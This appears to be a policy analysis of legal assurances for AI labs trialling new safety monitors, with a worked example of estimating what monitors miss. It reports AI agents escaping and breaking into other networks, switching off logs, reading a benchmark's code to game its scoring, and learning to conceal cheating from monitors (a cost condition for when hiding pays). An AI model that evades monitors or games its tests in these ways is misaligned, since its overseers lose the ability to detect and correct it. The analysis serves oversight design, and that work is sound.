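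On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The suit does not concern shared detectors, and public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement. But even an unsuccessful case can be expensive to defend, and minutes of joint safety meetings would be an obvious thing for the plaintiffs to request.

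Labs have openly disagreed about how serious this risk is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work does not need to wait for one.

### Fears that labs have not voiced

No lab appears to have said publicly that it avoided searching its logs, trying a new monitor on users' conversations or running a security test because of legal risk. The idea that legal risk deters labs from these activities is an inference from the law and from the experience of other industries.

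Labs' behaviour in 2026 gives mixed support to that inference. After the Hugging Face attack, several labs searched their records and published embarrassing results, but by then regulators and journalists were asking questions, so staying silent was also risky. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the attack. But it limited them to activity in the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, even though it acknowledged noticing irregularities in May, according to Mission Local. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had responded.

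A lawyer preparing for litigation would probably have advised similar limits, since those are the questions a court would ask about negligence. OpenAI may equally have wanted a quick report or feared exposing security weaknesses. Outsiders would find it even harder to detect a decision never to run a test, because the lab would have no results to publish and little reason to announce the decision.

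## What assurances have AI labs been offered?

Governments have offered AI labs few assurances, and most of these protect approved products or reports of cyberattacks rather than trials of new safety techniques. The closest fits are a Texas statute that protects companies that find their own violations through testing, and a British power to authorise tests that would otherwise be crimes. The position on 8 December 2026 was as follows:

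| Measure | Status | Whom it protects, and from what | Does it cover a trial of a safety technique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memo on cyber reports | Agencies have 12 months to propose relief | Companies that volunteer reports, from federal agencies | Not the trial, and only some findings |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | In force until 11 December | Companies that monitor their systems or share threat data, from lawsuits and regulators | Yes, if the technique detects cyberattacks |
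| SANDBOX Act | Federal bill | Companies with an approved AI project, from federal regulations | Rarely, for a lab |
| Texas AI governance act | In force | Companies that find their own violations, from the state's Attorney General | Findings only, and only under that act |
| California SB 813 | Failed to pass in 2025 | Developers of certified models, from injury claims | No |
| Business review letter | Available on request | The firms that ask, from federal antitrust enforcement | Yes, if labs plan it jointly |
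| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | In force | Joint research ventures, from triple damages | Yes, if labs run it jointly |
| EU AI Act, Article 57 | Law, but depends on national sandboxes | Sandbox participants, from fines | Only for AI systems not yet on the market |
| First-year leniency under the EU code of practice | Ended in August 2026 | Companies that signed the code, from the AI Office | Only indirectly |
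| UK authorised testing | Needs regulations and an authorisation | Approved testers, from prosecution | Yes, for tests involving abuse material |
| Companies' own safe harbours | Voluntary | Outside researchers, from the company | Only tests by outsiders |

### The White House and incident reports

In October, the Super Intelligence Force told labs to disclose incidents immediately but offered them nothing in return. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for labs to report incidents.

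Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that month that invites far more reports than California requires. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the lab is affected. They also want to hear about near-misses. A lab that ran a new monitor over last year's logs could find dozens of each. Hoefer describes channels for sharing them with the agencies, but doesn't describe any promise about what the agencies would do with them.

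The task force discussed easing liability in November, and accounts differ over who would benefit. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that describes two separate ideas from the 12 November meeting. One was a set of national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. The other was a way for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy firms, to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. On this account, the legal protection was for likely victims of attacks.

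LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) gives a very different account, in which the task force encouraged regulators not to punish AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software company Emergent, goes further, saying the task force urged agencies to limit AI companies' liability for 12 months if they voluntarily report critical incidents.

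The memo that followed, dated 7 December, fits the Reuters account better. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), which cites Bloomberg, says the administration wants companies to share more about "the cyber threats they face", including incidents that no law requires them to disclose. Agencies are to review their existing policies and suggest how companies that report could face less liability. Companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on the same Bloomberg story, adds that the memo covers both individuals and companies that report in order to repair or prevent harm. In both accounts, the 12 months are the time agencies have to act, whereas Emergent had presented them as a period of reduced liability.

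The memo therefore appears to cover reports of cyberattacks and vulnerabilities from any company, with no special protection for labs that report on their own models. A lab could still benefit if its model's behaviour was a cyber incident. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the lab could argue that its report described a break-in and the weaknesses that allowed it. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police involved no break-in, so the memo would probably not cover a report of it. Since both accounts rely on Bloomberg's, the agencies' proposals could differ in what they cover.

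Even a lab that would qualify for protection has none yet, because the memo is only a request for agencies to propose protections. The White House also cannot restrain California's Attorney General, the European Commission or private plaintiffs. They have brought or are considering most of the actions over the summer's incidents.

### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

According to the Korean article, the memo is meant to widen the protection given by the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law lets private companies monitor their computer systems for cyber threats and share what they learn with the government and each other. CRS's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing by Congress's research service, lists the protections companies get in return. The act shields them from liability for the monitoring and sharing it authorises, and from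 antitrust liability for taking part. It also exempts the shared information from federal and state disclosure rules and stops governments from using it to regulate a company's lawful activities.

This is the only federal measure in the table that protects monitoring itself. A lab testing a new detector for intruders trying to steal its model weights is monitoring its own systems for a cybersecurity purpose, so the act should protect it from a lawsuit claiming that the monitoring broke wiretap law. Using a classifier to search users' conversations for signs of self-harm or fraud would probably not qualify.

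The act fits a lab's own failures less well. The government's sharing programme covers indicators, which CRS describes as technical signs that an attack is imminent, under way or may already have happened. A lab could share the technique its escaped agents used to enter another network, but a full account of why its monitor missed them for a week would go well beyond an indicator. The bar on regulatory use also covers only lawful activities, and a regulator could argue that the break-in was unlawful. CRS notes that the act does not specifically address AI.

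The act expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to run through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill with that extension. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

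The lapses give limited evidence of how much legal protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of cybersecurity companies, said he had seen little change in sharing without a long-term extension, but industry groups told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the act's legal certainty. Both could be right if companies kept sharing through short gaps because they expected Congress to close them. On AI, Bureaucracy Times reports that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office called uncertainty over liability a key reason companies are reluctant to share voluntarily. The office listed long-term liability protection among 16 policy options.

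### Bills in Congress

Under an executive order of June 2026, labs voluntarily let the US government test some models before release. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* describes lingering questions about what developers receive in exchange.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let a company developing or using AI ask the White House's science office to arrange a waiver from a federal regulation that hindered it. The company would have to explain how it would mitigate risks to health, safety and consumers. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

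The act would do little for a lab's safety trials, because there are few federal regulations on detection to waive, and the lab's main risks come from statutes, state law and private claims. The bank in the running example might gain more, since its monitoring duties come from federal regulations. It could in principle ask to rely on its new model alone for some customers during the trial.

Another bill, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing the model and its known failures, and update them within 30 days of discovering a new failure, including one found in a trial. The protection would cover the product itself, and a developer that acted recklessly would lose it.

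The main federal proposals of late 2026 lean towards more liability. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under the draft, a lab whose agent escaped during a test of a new monitor would face a clearer legal claim than it does now. The draft and the two main competing proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

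### Texas and California

Texas has gone furthest towards protecting companies from liability for violations they find through testing. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or producing child sexual abuse material. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. A company is not liable if it discovers its violation through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

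The Texas defence is much stronger than the US bank supervisors' promise that action "will not necessarily" follow, because it is in a statute that courts must apply. It covers very little, though. Most of the act's prohibitions apply only to companies that intended a harm, such as encouraging self-harm, so a lab that tries a new monitor is unlikely to find that it has violated them. The defence does not extend to negligence claims, other Texas laws or other states. The act also sets up a sandbox, in which companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months while the state waives some of its rules.

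California considered a different kind of protection in Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. Under the original bill, the state's Attorney General would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models as meeting their safety standards. If a certified model contributed to an injury or property damage, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. The bill did not pass that year, and California adopted SB 53 instead. Fathom, a nonprofit that supported the bill, has continued to promote such bodies to other states as "independent verification organisations".

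A certificate of this kind could even discourage trials. Suppose the certifier approved a model with a particular monitor, and the lab then wanted to try a better monitor on a tenth of its users. Unless the certifier's rules allowed experiments, the lab would risk losing its defence in claims involving those users. Upstart faced a similar choice when its no-action letter was not updated quickly enough to cover changes to its lending model.

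SB 53 contains two narrower protections. Incident reports that labs send to the state are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and claimants cannot use that law to obtain them. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that honestly described its monitor as reliable, and then learned from a trial that it was not, could use this exception to defend its earlier statement. Neither protects a lab from claims under the unfair competition law that California used to sue OpenAI.

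### Antitrust relief for joint work

Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, but labs have not received one. Even if a federal agency promised not to prosecute labs for discussing safety together, private plaintiffs could still sue. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *AI & Antitrust*).

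Labs that want to test a shared detector already have several options, including asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which works much like a no-action letter. The labs describe their plans and supply the relevant documents, and the department states its present enforcement intentions. It considers only proposed conduct, so the labs must apply before they start. The department can later change its mind, but according to its regulation, it has never brought a criminal prosecution after such a letter if the applicant had disclosed everything.

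In 2014, the US Department of Justice set a close precedent when it said it did not intend to challenge a platform planned by CyberPoint International. Companies would use the platform to share details of cyberattacks, with a ban on exchanging prices and other commercially sensitive information. Labs could design a similar scheme for exchanging examples of prompts that defeat their monitors.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research more durable protection. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of forming a joint research venture are liable only for a plaintiff's actual losses, instead of three times that amount. Courts must also weigh the venture's benefits to competition before ruling it illegal. Joint testing of a monitor would fit the act's definition of research well, but an agreement to delay releases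 until models pass the test would not obviously fit, because the act excludes restrictions that the research does not reasonably require.

For wider cooperation, the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Participants then have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones, for what they do under the agreement. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. For AI labs, the government would have to show why their cooperation was necessary for national defence, and officials would supervise their meetings.

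### Article 57 and the code of practice in the EU

The EU's AI Act protects companies from fines under certain conditions. Article 57 requires each member state to provide a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can develop and test innovative AI systems for a limited time before putting them on the market. If a company keeps to the plan it agreed with the national authority and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for infringing the Act. If another regulator, such as a data protection authority, helped supervise the project and gave guidance on the law it enforces, the company cannot be fined under that law either.

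Participating companies remain liable for any damage that their experiments cause to others, so an injured person can still seek compensation and the company still has a reason to be careful. Authorities can also suspend a test if it creates a serious risk that the company cannot mitigate.

The clause on other regulators could be valuable to a lab. A lab that trials a misuse classifier on users' conversations risks a large fine under data protection law. If a data protection authority took part in the sandbox and approved how the lab would select, store and delete the conversations, the lab could run the trial without fear of that fine.

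A lab would have more trouble using Article 57 for models that are already public. The sandbox is for AI systems that have not yet been released. A new monitor might qualify, but the model it monitors would usually be on the market already. Also, the European Commission, rather than a national authority, fines developers of general-purpose models under a separate article, and it is doubtful whether a promise to participants in a national sandbox would bind the Commission. In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting its AI Office run an EU-level sandbox for systems built by the developers of the underlying models, which would partly solve this problem.

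The code of practice for general-purpose models also encourages new safety methods. Its safety chapter says that the best methods are still developing. If a lab can demonstrate that an alternative achieves equal or better safety, the code treats it as an advance that others might adopt. This helps a lab that has finished a successful trial, but not one whose trial is still under way or has failed, because that lab cannot show equal or better safety. A parallel run would again avoid the problem.

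In July 2025 the Commission also promised a year of leniency to labs that signed the code. If they did not fully implement their commitments at once, the AI Office would regard them as acting in good faith and work with them instead of treating them as violators. The year ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The leniency rewarded companies for signing and gave them time to try out ways of complying, but it applied equally to labs that were testing a better monitor and labs that were simply late.

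### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

The UK has legislated for safety tests that could themselves be crimes. In November 2025 the government amended its Crime and Policing Bill so that ministers could authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to check whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. The power also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The bill has since become the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

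Under the act, ministers must make regulations and authorise the testers. A lab that prompts its model for illegal images without that authorisation can still commit an offence, because the act does not give every developer a general defence. The government said it would consult experts on how to keep the tests secure and protect the testers. These conditions matter because a test could create new illegal images, which the tester must then store safely or destroy.

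An authorised lab could measure how often its safeguards fail, instead of guessing from the written requests its filter blocks, and could compare old and new safeguards on the same requests. This makes the British measure a better fit for safety trials than most sandboxes. The measure protects the testing itself, but leaves open what a regulator could do if a test showed that a released model had been producing abuse images for months. A lab testing the same model in the United States would still need to comply with US law.

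The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the power but wanted testing to be compulsory. The law removes one reason not to test, but, as with any optional assurance, a lab can still decline because it finds testing expensive or would rather not know the results.

### Promises from companies to outside testers

Some assurances come from the labs themselves. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues observed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of service often prohibit the behaviour outside researchers need to test. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon looks much like someone who wants the weapon, so the company may close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

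"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To stop malicious users from claiming the same protection, the company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or offer an independent appeal against suspensions.

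HackerOne, which runs schemes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research on its AI systems as authorised, take no legal action over it, relax terms of service that would prevent the tests, and support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. The EU code of practice similarly commits labs not to retaliate against the independent evaluators they give access to, provided the evaluators avoid harm and follow the rules on disclosure.

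These promises have some legal force because a company can consent to tests of its own computers, and a researcher with that consent may not be breaking computer-misuse law. But the company cannot consent for a third party whose computers the test reaches, or make it lawful to generate abuse images. It also cannot stop a prosecutor from deciding that the research was not in good faith. Researchers can take some comfort from a 2022 Justice Department policy that directs federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research.

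Under a company safe harbour, a lab gives up its right to sue outside researchers but gains no legal protection itself. If researchers find that a monitor misses a third of serious violations, a regulator can use their report against the lab. A lab that adopts HackerOne's framework may therefore increase the chance that somebody documents its failures. Some labs accept this because they want researchers to find flaws before attackers do.

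### Whether this amounts to immunity for developers

Critics argue that such measures excuse AI companies from harm they cause. LeMagIT's headline on the November discussions translates as "the United States wants to let the models play in peace". Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the SANDBOX Act would let companies experiment on the public while exempt from the rules meant to protect it. Opponents of SB 813 feared that developers would choose the most lenient certifier and then use its certificate to defend themselves against claims by injured people.

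Supporters reply that the protections come with conditions. Cruz's bill would require companies to mitigate the risks they create, and agencies could refuse to grant protection. Under the White House memo, companies would have to fix what they report. SB 813's supporters said the Attorney General could withdraw a certifier's licence, and that safety standards would improve faster if private bodies kept them up to date.

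The critics have the stronger argument where a measure takes away a victim's claim. SB 813 would have left some injured people to prove their case against a developer that held a certificate, and the RISE Act would remove some claims altogether. Their argument is much weaker against Article 57, which bars fines but does not affect claims for damages, and against the British testing power, which is meant to find dangers before anyone is harmed.

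Penalty relief for labs that report incidents is harder to judge. If reporting an escape removed every penalty for it, a lab would have less reason to pay for containment, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts. Yet the threat of penalties has not produced prompt reports. Constantin notes that AI companies disclosed some of this year's breakouts only after independent researchers had found them. An agency could address both problems by reducing the penalty only for labs that report an incident before anyone else discovers it, and keeping the full penalty for careless containment.

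## How could an assurance for AI safety trials be written?

No regulator appears to have published an assurance for labs that test new monitors, but several proposals come close. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for labs that report incidents early and candidly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes them for outside auditors and researchers who test AI systems in good faith. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. A monitor trial also needs terms on what happens to the old monitor and how to interpret misses. The draft terms below and the arguments for them are original except where cited.

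### An invented trial

A lab runs AI agents that write software. Its existing monitor reads each agent's actions and alerts investigators if, for example, an agent switches off a log. The lab builds a new monitor that also reads the agent's written reasoning and runs both monitors on the same 1,000,000 agent sessions over three months.

The old monitor finds 60 confirmed problems and the new one finds 140, including 50 that both find. The trial has therefore revealed 90 problems that the old monitor missed, and the old monitor alone caught another 10. In three of the 90, an agent logged in to another company's computers.

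The lab can use the overlap to estimate how many problems both monitors missed. This method, called capture-recapture, is best known for counting wild animals. The new monitor caught 50 of the 60 problems the old monitor found, or about 83%. If it caught the same share of all problems, then the 140 it found are about 83% of the total, and the estimated total is 60 × 140 / 50 = 168.

| | New monitor caught it | New monitor missed it | Total |
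|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor caught it | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Old monitor missed it | 90 | about 18 | about 108 |
| Total | 140 | about 28 | about 168 |

On this estimate, the old monitor caught about 36% of the problems, the new one caught about 83%, and both missed about 18.

The calculation assumes that the monitors are independent, so the new one is no more likely to catch a problem the old one caught than any other problem. This is probably untrue of real monitors, because both will more easily spot an agent that openly disables a log than one that does so through a series of innocent-looking steps. If so, the old monitor's 60 finds are mostly easy cases, and the new monitor does better on them than on problems in general. That makes 83% too high and 168 too low.

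If there were another 100 problems that neither monitor could detect, the lab would get the same counts and the same estimate of 168. But the true total would be 268, and the new monitor would have caught only 52% of the problems.

The lab could not tell from the counts alone that its estimate was too low. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents' logs when the true number of actions was known. Two of the logs tended to lose records in the same outages. When Theodoro used only those two, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in just 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low, out of roughly 330. When Theodoro compared the logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end, the interval contained the true number in 269 runs.

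The lab should therefore add a third check that works differently from both monitors. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of the method's use in public health, strongly recommends at least three sources. The lab could also plant known problems and count how many each monitor catches. Reading sessions at random would be much less efficient. If the monitors had missed 18 problems, staff would have to read about 55,000 sessions to expect to find one.

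### Who issues it

> The state Attorney General issues this assurance, after taking advice from technical experts who have disclosed any financial ties to AI companies.

A regulator can promise to withhold only the powers it has. The US government's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, has more technical knowledge than most regulators, but it has few penalties to waive because it works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Its independence is also in doubt, since the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53 and the state's unfair competition law, so a promise from the Attorney General is far more valuable to a lab.

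However, the Attorney General would need expert help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed federal pre-release test would bind labs only as far as the evaluator's capacity allows. The same applies to an assurance, because a lab would in effect set its own terms if officials could not tell a serious trial from one designed to find little.

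Outside auditors could supply some of the expertise. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that leading AI companies have agreed to hire safety auditors by 31 December. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors who depend on a lab for work may also hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

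There are also very few applicants, as the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. The Attorney General could negotiate each letter in detail, but would never see the thousands of cases from which the SEC learned to write Rule 144. A generous letter to one lab could give it an advantage over the others, so the Attorney General should offer them all the same terms.

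An official's statement that "the government supports responsible experimentation" would fail at this first step, because it does not bind anyone who can penalise the lab.

### Which techniques qualify

> This assurance covers trials of new methods for detecting unsafe behaviour by AI models or misuse of them. Before a trial starts, the lab files a plan setting out what the new method should detect that the current one misses, and how the lab will measure this.

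The regulator could instead list approved techniques. A list is easier to apply, and a lab can see at once whether its monitor is on it. But researchers invent new kinds of monitor quickly, and a list would exclude the newest ones until the regulator updated it. Describing techniques by their purpose would stay current for longer but would lead to more arguments about what the description covers.

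If the letter covered any "innovative safety technique", a lab could use its protection to trial a monitor whose only advantage was being cheaper. Such a monitor can still be worth testing, since a lab might use it to watch sessions that nobody watches now. The lab would only have to explain this in its plan and measure what the cheaper monitor misses. Filing the plan in advance also stops a lab from relabelling an embarrassing incident as a trial.

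The draft leaves out tests that deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, such as the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Those tests can harm outsiders no matter how good the monitor is, so they need separate terms on containment.

### Whether the old monitor stays on

> The lab keeps the old monitor, its investigators and their response speed at or above the levels in the annex until the regulator agrees in writing to a reduction.

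An assurance given to a bank can refer to the bank's legal duty to monitor and report, but AI labs have no settled baseline duty of this kind. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing rules generally require a company only to have some kind of safety policy. SB 53 includes no systematic way to check that labs follow their safety policies, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

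A letter that only told the lab to "follow its safety framework" would be weak, because the lab could amend the framework and then switch the monitor off. The annex makes the lab's current practice a fixed minimum for the length of the trial, but a careless lab would start with a low minimum. The regulator could require improvements first, though that might delay a trial at the lab with the most to gain from it. A common standard would help, and according to Stan, six companies have set dates in January to agree on control standards.

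The case for letting a lab switch the old monitor off sooner is that running both in parallel is expensive and can't show how agents would behave if only the new monitor were watching them.

In the example, the 10 problems that only the old monitor caught are a good reason to wait. The lab misses an estimated 18 problems with both monitors running, and would miss 28 with the new one alone. Investigators should first find out what the 10 have in common. If they all involved a type of file that the new monitor cannot read, engineers might be able to fix that in a week. If one of them could have led to a catastrophe, a better average would not justify turning off the only monitor that caught it.

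If the assurance required only "adequate monitoring", the lab could argue that 83% is better than 36% and switch the old monitor off immediately. It would be safer to correct the new monitor's blind spots first and then switch the old one off for a small share of low-risk agents, much as the railway waivers reduced visual inspections on selected routes.

### What it protects

> The regulator will not penalise the lab for running the trial according to its plan, or for the new monitor's poor performance. It will not penalise the lab for the old monitor's failure to detect a problem that the trial was the first to reveal, if the lab met the terms in the annex and its ordinary checks were unlikely to reveal the problem. It will not treat the difference between the monitors' results as proof that the old monitor was inadequate.

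The condition about ordinary checks comes from the nuclear fire-safety policy, and would exclude a lab that had stopped reading its alerts.

In the example, the 90 new finds do not by themselves prove that the lab was negligent. The regulator can still judge the old monitor, but must base that judgment on what the lab knew and did before the trial. If a memo from the previous year had warned that the monitor missed most problems, the regulator could act on it, as the authorities did with U.S. Bank's memo.

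The regulator could promise less, as bank supervisors did in 2018 when they said only that action would not "necessarily" follow. This would leave it free to act, but a cautious lawyer would still advise against the trial. Or it could promise to take no action over "anything the trial reveals". A lab could then run its trial on sessions containing problems it already knew about and avoid action over all of them. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits.

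### What it never protects

> This assurance does not cover deliberate harm, concealment or false statements. It also does not cover a problem that the lab fails to contain at once or repair by the date it agrees with the regulator. A repair is complete when a monitor that the lab did not use in training confirms it. The regulator keeps its power to stop the trial or restrict a model.

Under this term, the lab has to repair all 90 problems, as well as the 60 that the old monitor found. The draft requires immediate containment, such as removing the agents' access to outside networks, and lets the regulator agree a date for each repair. A single deadline, such as the 60 days EPA normally allows, would be simple to enforce, but some faults may require the lab to retrain a model, and a short deadline would encourage superficial fixes.

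An AI model can learn to evade its monitor, which is a difficulty banks don't have. If the lab retrained its model by penalising whatever the new monitor flags, and alerts then fell from 140 to 14, the model might be behaving better or might only be hiding its misbehaviour better.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a mathematical model to work out when hiding pays. Suppose the monitor detects open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with probability d_K, and concealment costs the model an amount c, measured as a share of the reward for completing the task. If the lab withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, concealed cheating pays better than open cheating when

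d_O − d_K > c

If the monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating (invented figures), a model that cheats does better by hiding it, as long as hiding takes away less than half of the full reward. The model might still work honestly on tasks it expects to solve. If cheating and hiding it barely reduce the reward, the penalty stops cheating on tasks the model cannot solve honestly only when the monitor catches nearly all concealed cheating.

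Hochberg recommends repairing the test or environment that rewarded the behaviour, and keeping an independent monitor out of training to check the result. Keeping the monitor out may mean giving up some capability. In one experiment Hochberg cites, a model trained on its monitor's verdicts was at first more capable than one trained without them. The check may also fail, because a model that has learned to evade one monitor may evade the independent one too. Still, under a letter that required only "corrective action", the fall from 140 to 14 would count as a success without any check.

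An assurance could also exclude findings that involve serious harm, as EPA's policy does. This would show victims that the regulator takes the harm seriously, but it would give the lab the strongest reason to fear the most important findings. If the lab met the other conditions, the draft protects it for having missed such a problem, but not for any separate wrong that caused the harm.

The draft also limits penalties but not the regulator's power to intervene. The FAA gave up using flight data even for some safety measures, and seems to have lost little. An AI regulator should be more cautious, because a single failure might be catastrophic. The damage could exceed everything the lab owns, so the threat of a fine would deter too little, and the power to stop a model beforehand would matter more.

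### What the lab reports

> The lab makes every report the law requires. If it confirms a problem that affected outside systems or could have caused serious harm, it also tells the regulator within 72 hours. Each month it reports the number of confirmed problems, the progress of repairs and the number of alerts still awaiting investigation. It keeps the records of each confirmed problem for two years.

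If the regulator asked for every alert as it arose, the lab would find it harder to hide anything, but a small office could not read them all. If it asked only for "significant" problems, the lab could decide that none qualified. A requirement to report "all issues promptly" might be the worst option, because it leaves unclear whether an alert becomes an issue when the monitor raises it or when an investigator confirms it. The monthly count of uninvestigated alerts lets the regulator see whether the lab is delaying confirmation to avoid reporting.

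The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes and need different mechanisms. In the example, the lab would report the three break-ins within 72 hours of confirming them and warn the companies affected. The other 87 would appear in the monthly figures, unless the law required more. Separately, the lab could tell other labs which techniques its agents used, without revealing who was affected.

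The regulator might go further for the break-ins. GovAI recommends independently investigating sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and following up to make sure the developer carries out its repairs. Hochberg proposes that each report state how long the lab took to detect the behaviour and trace it to its own model, whether the fix removed the cause or only penalised the behaviour, and whether an independent monitor confirmed it.

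The regulator also has to interpret the totals fairly. The lab's confirmed problems have risen from 60 to 150 because it is looking harder. Apolitical's *Learning before harm* makes the same point about near misses in government, where a rise in reports may mean that staff are noticing more. If the regulator ranked labs by the number of problems they reported, it would penalise this lab for running the trial, even though it had kept its promise to the lab.

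### What the public learns

> The regulator publishes this assurance when the trial starts, and a summary of the results, good or bad, within three months of its end. It withholds details that would help a person or an AI model evade the monitors.

Publication lets other labs learn from a failed trial and makes special treatment easier to detect. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

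But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that pressure to disclose internal governance could discourage developers from scrutinising their own practices too closely. Publication can also help models work out how they are assessed. Hochberg notes that during the July incident OpenAI's agents read a benchmark's paper and code to work out how it would score them. An agent could use a detailed report on a monitor in the same way.

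In many industries, a regulator could publish results without naming the firm, but with roughly five labs, readers would probably guess which one it was. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. The draft follows this approach. Keeping results "confidential unless the lab agrees" would let the lab publicise only its successful trials.

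The summary should also explain how uncertain the estimate is. The lab can accurately report that the new monitor found 140 problems and the old one 60, but if it tells customers that the new monitor catches 83% of all problems, it should add that the true share is probably lower.

### How long it lasts and how it ends

> This assurance lasts six months, and the regulator may extend it once if the lab has met the milestones in its plan. It still applies after the lab updates a model or monitor, provided the lab tells the regulator within seven days and repeats the agreed tests. The regulator may suspend the trial immediately to prevent serious harm. Otherwise it gives reasons and 60 days' notice before withdrawing the assurance. The lab stays protected for what it did before withdrawal, unless it misled the regulator.

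A six-month term leaves time for the three-month run, repairs and a second test. Labs change their models too often for the results to stay reliable over a longer term. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that findings lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold.

The legal protection should not lapse in the same way. If the letter named one version of the model, the lab would lose its protection at the next update, or would have to wait for approval as Upstart did. If the letter covered "all successor models" without further conditions, the lab could use results from an old model to justify weaker monitoring of a new one. Under the draft, an update does not end the lab's protection, but any permission to reduce the old monitor should pause until the lab has repeated the tests on the new model.

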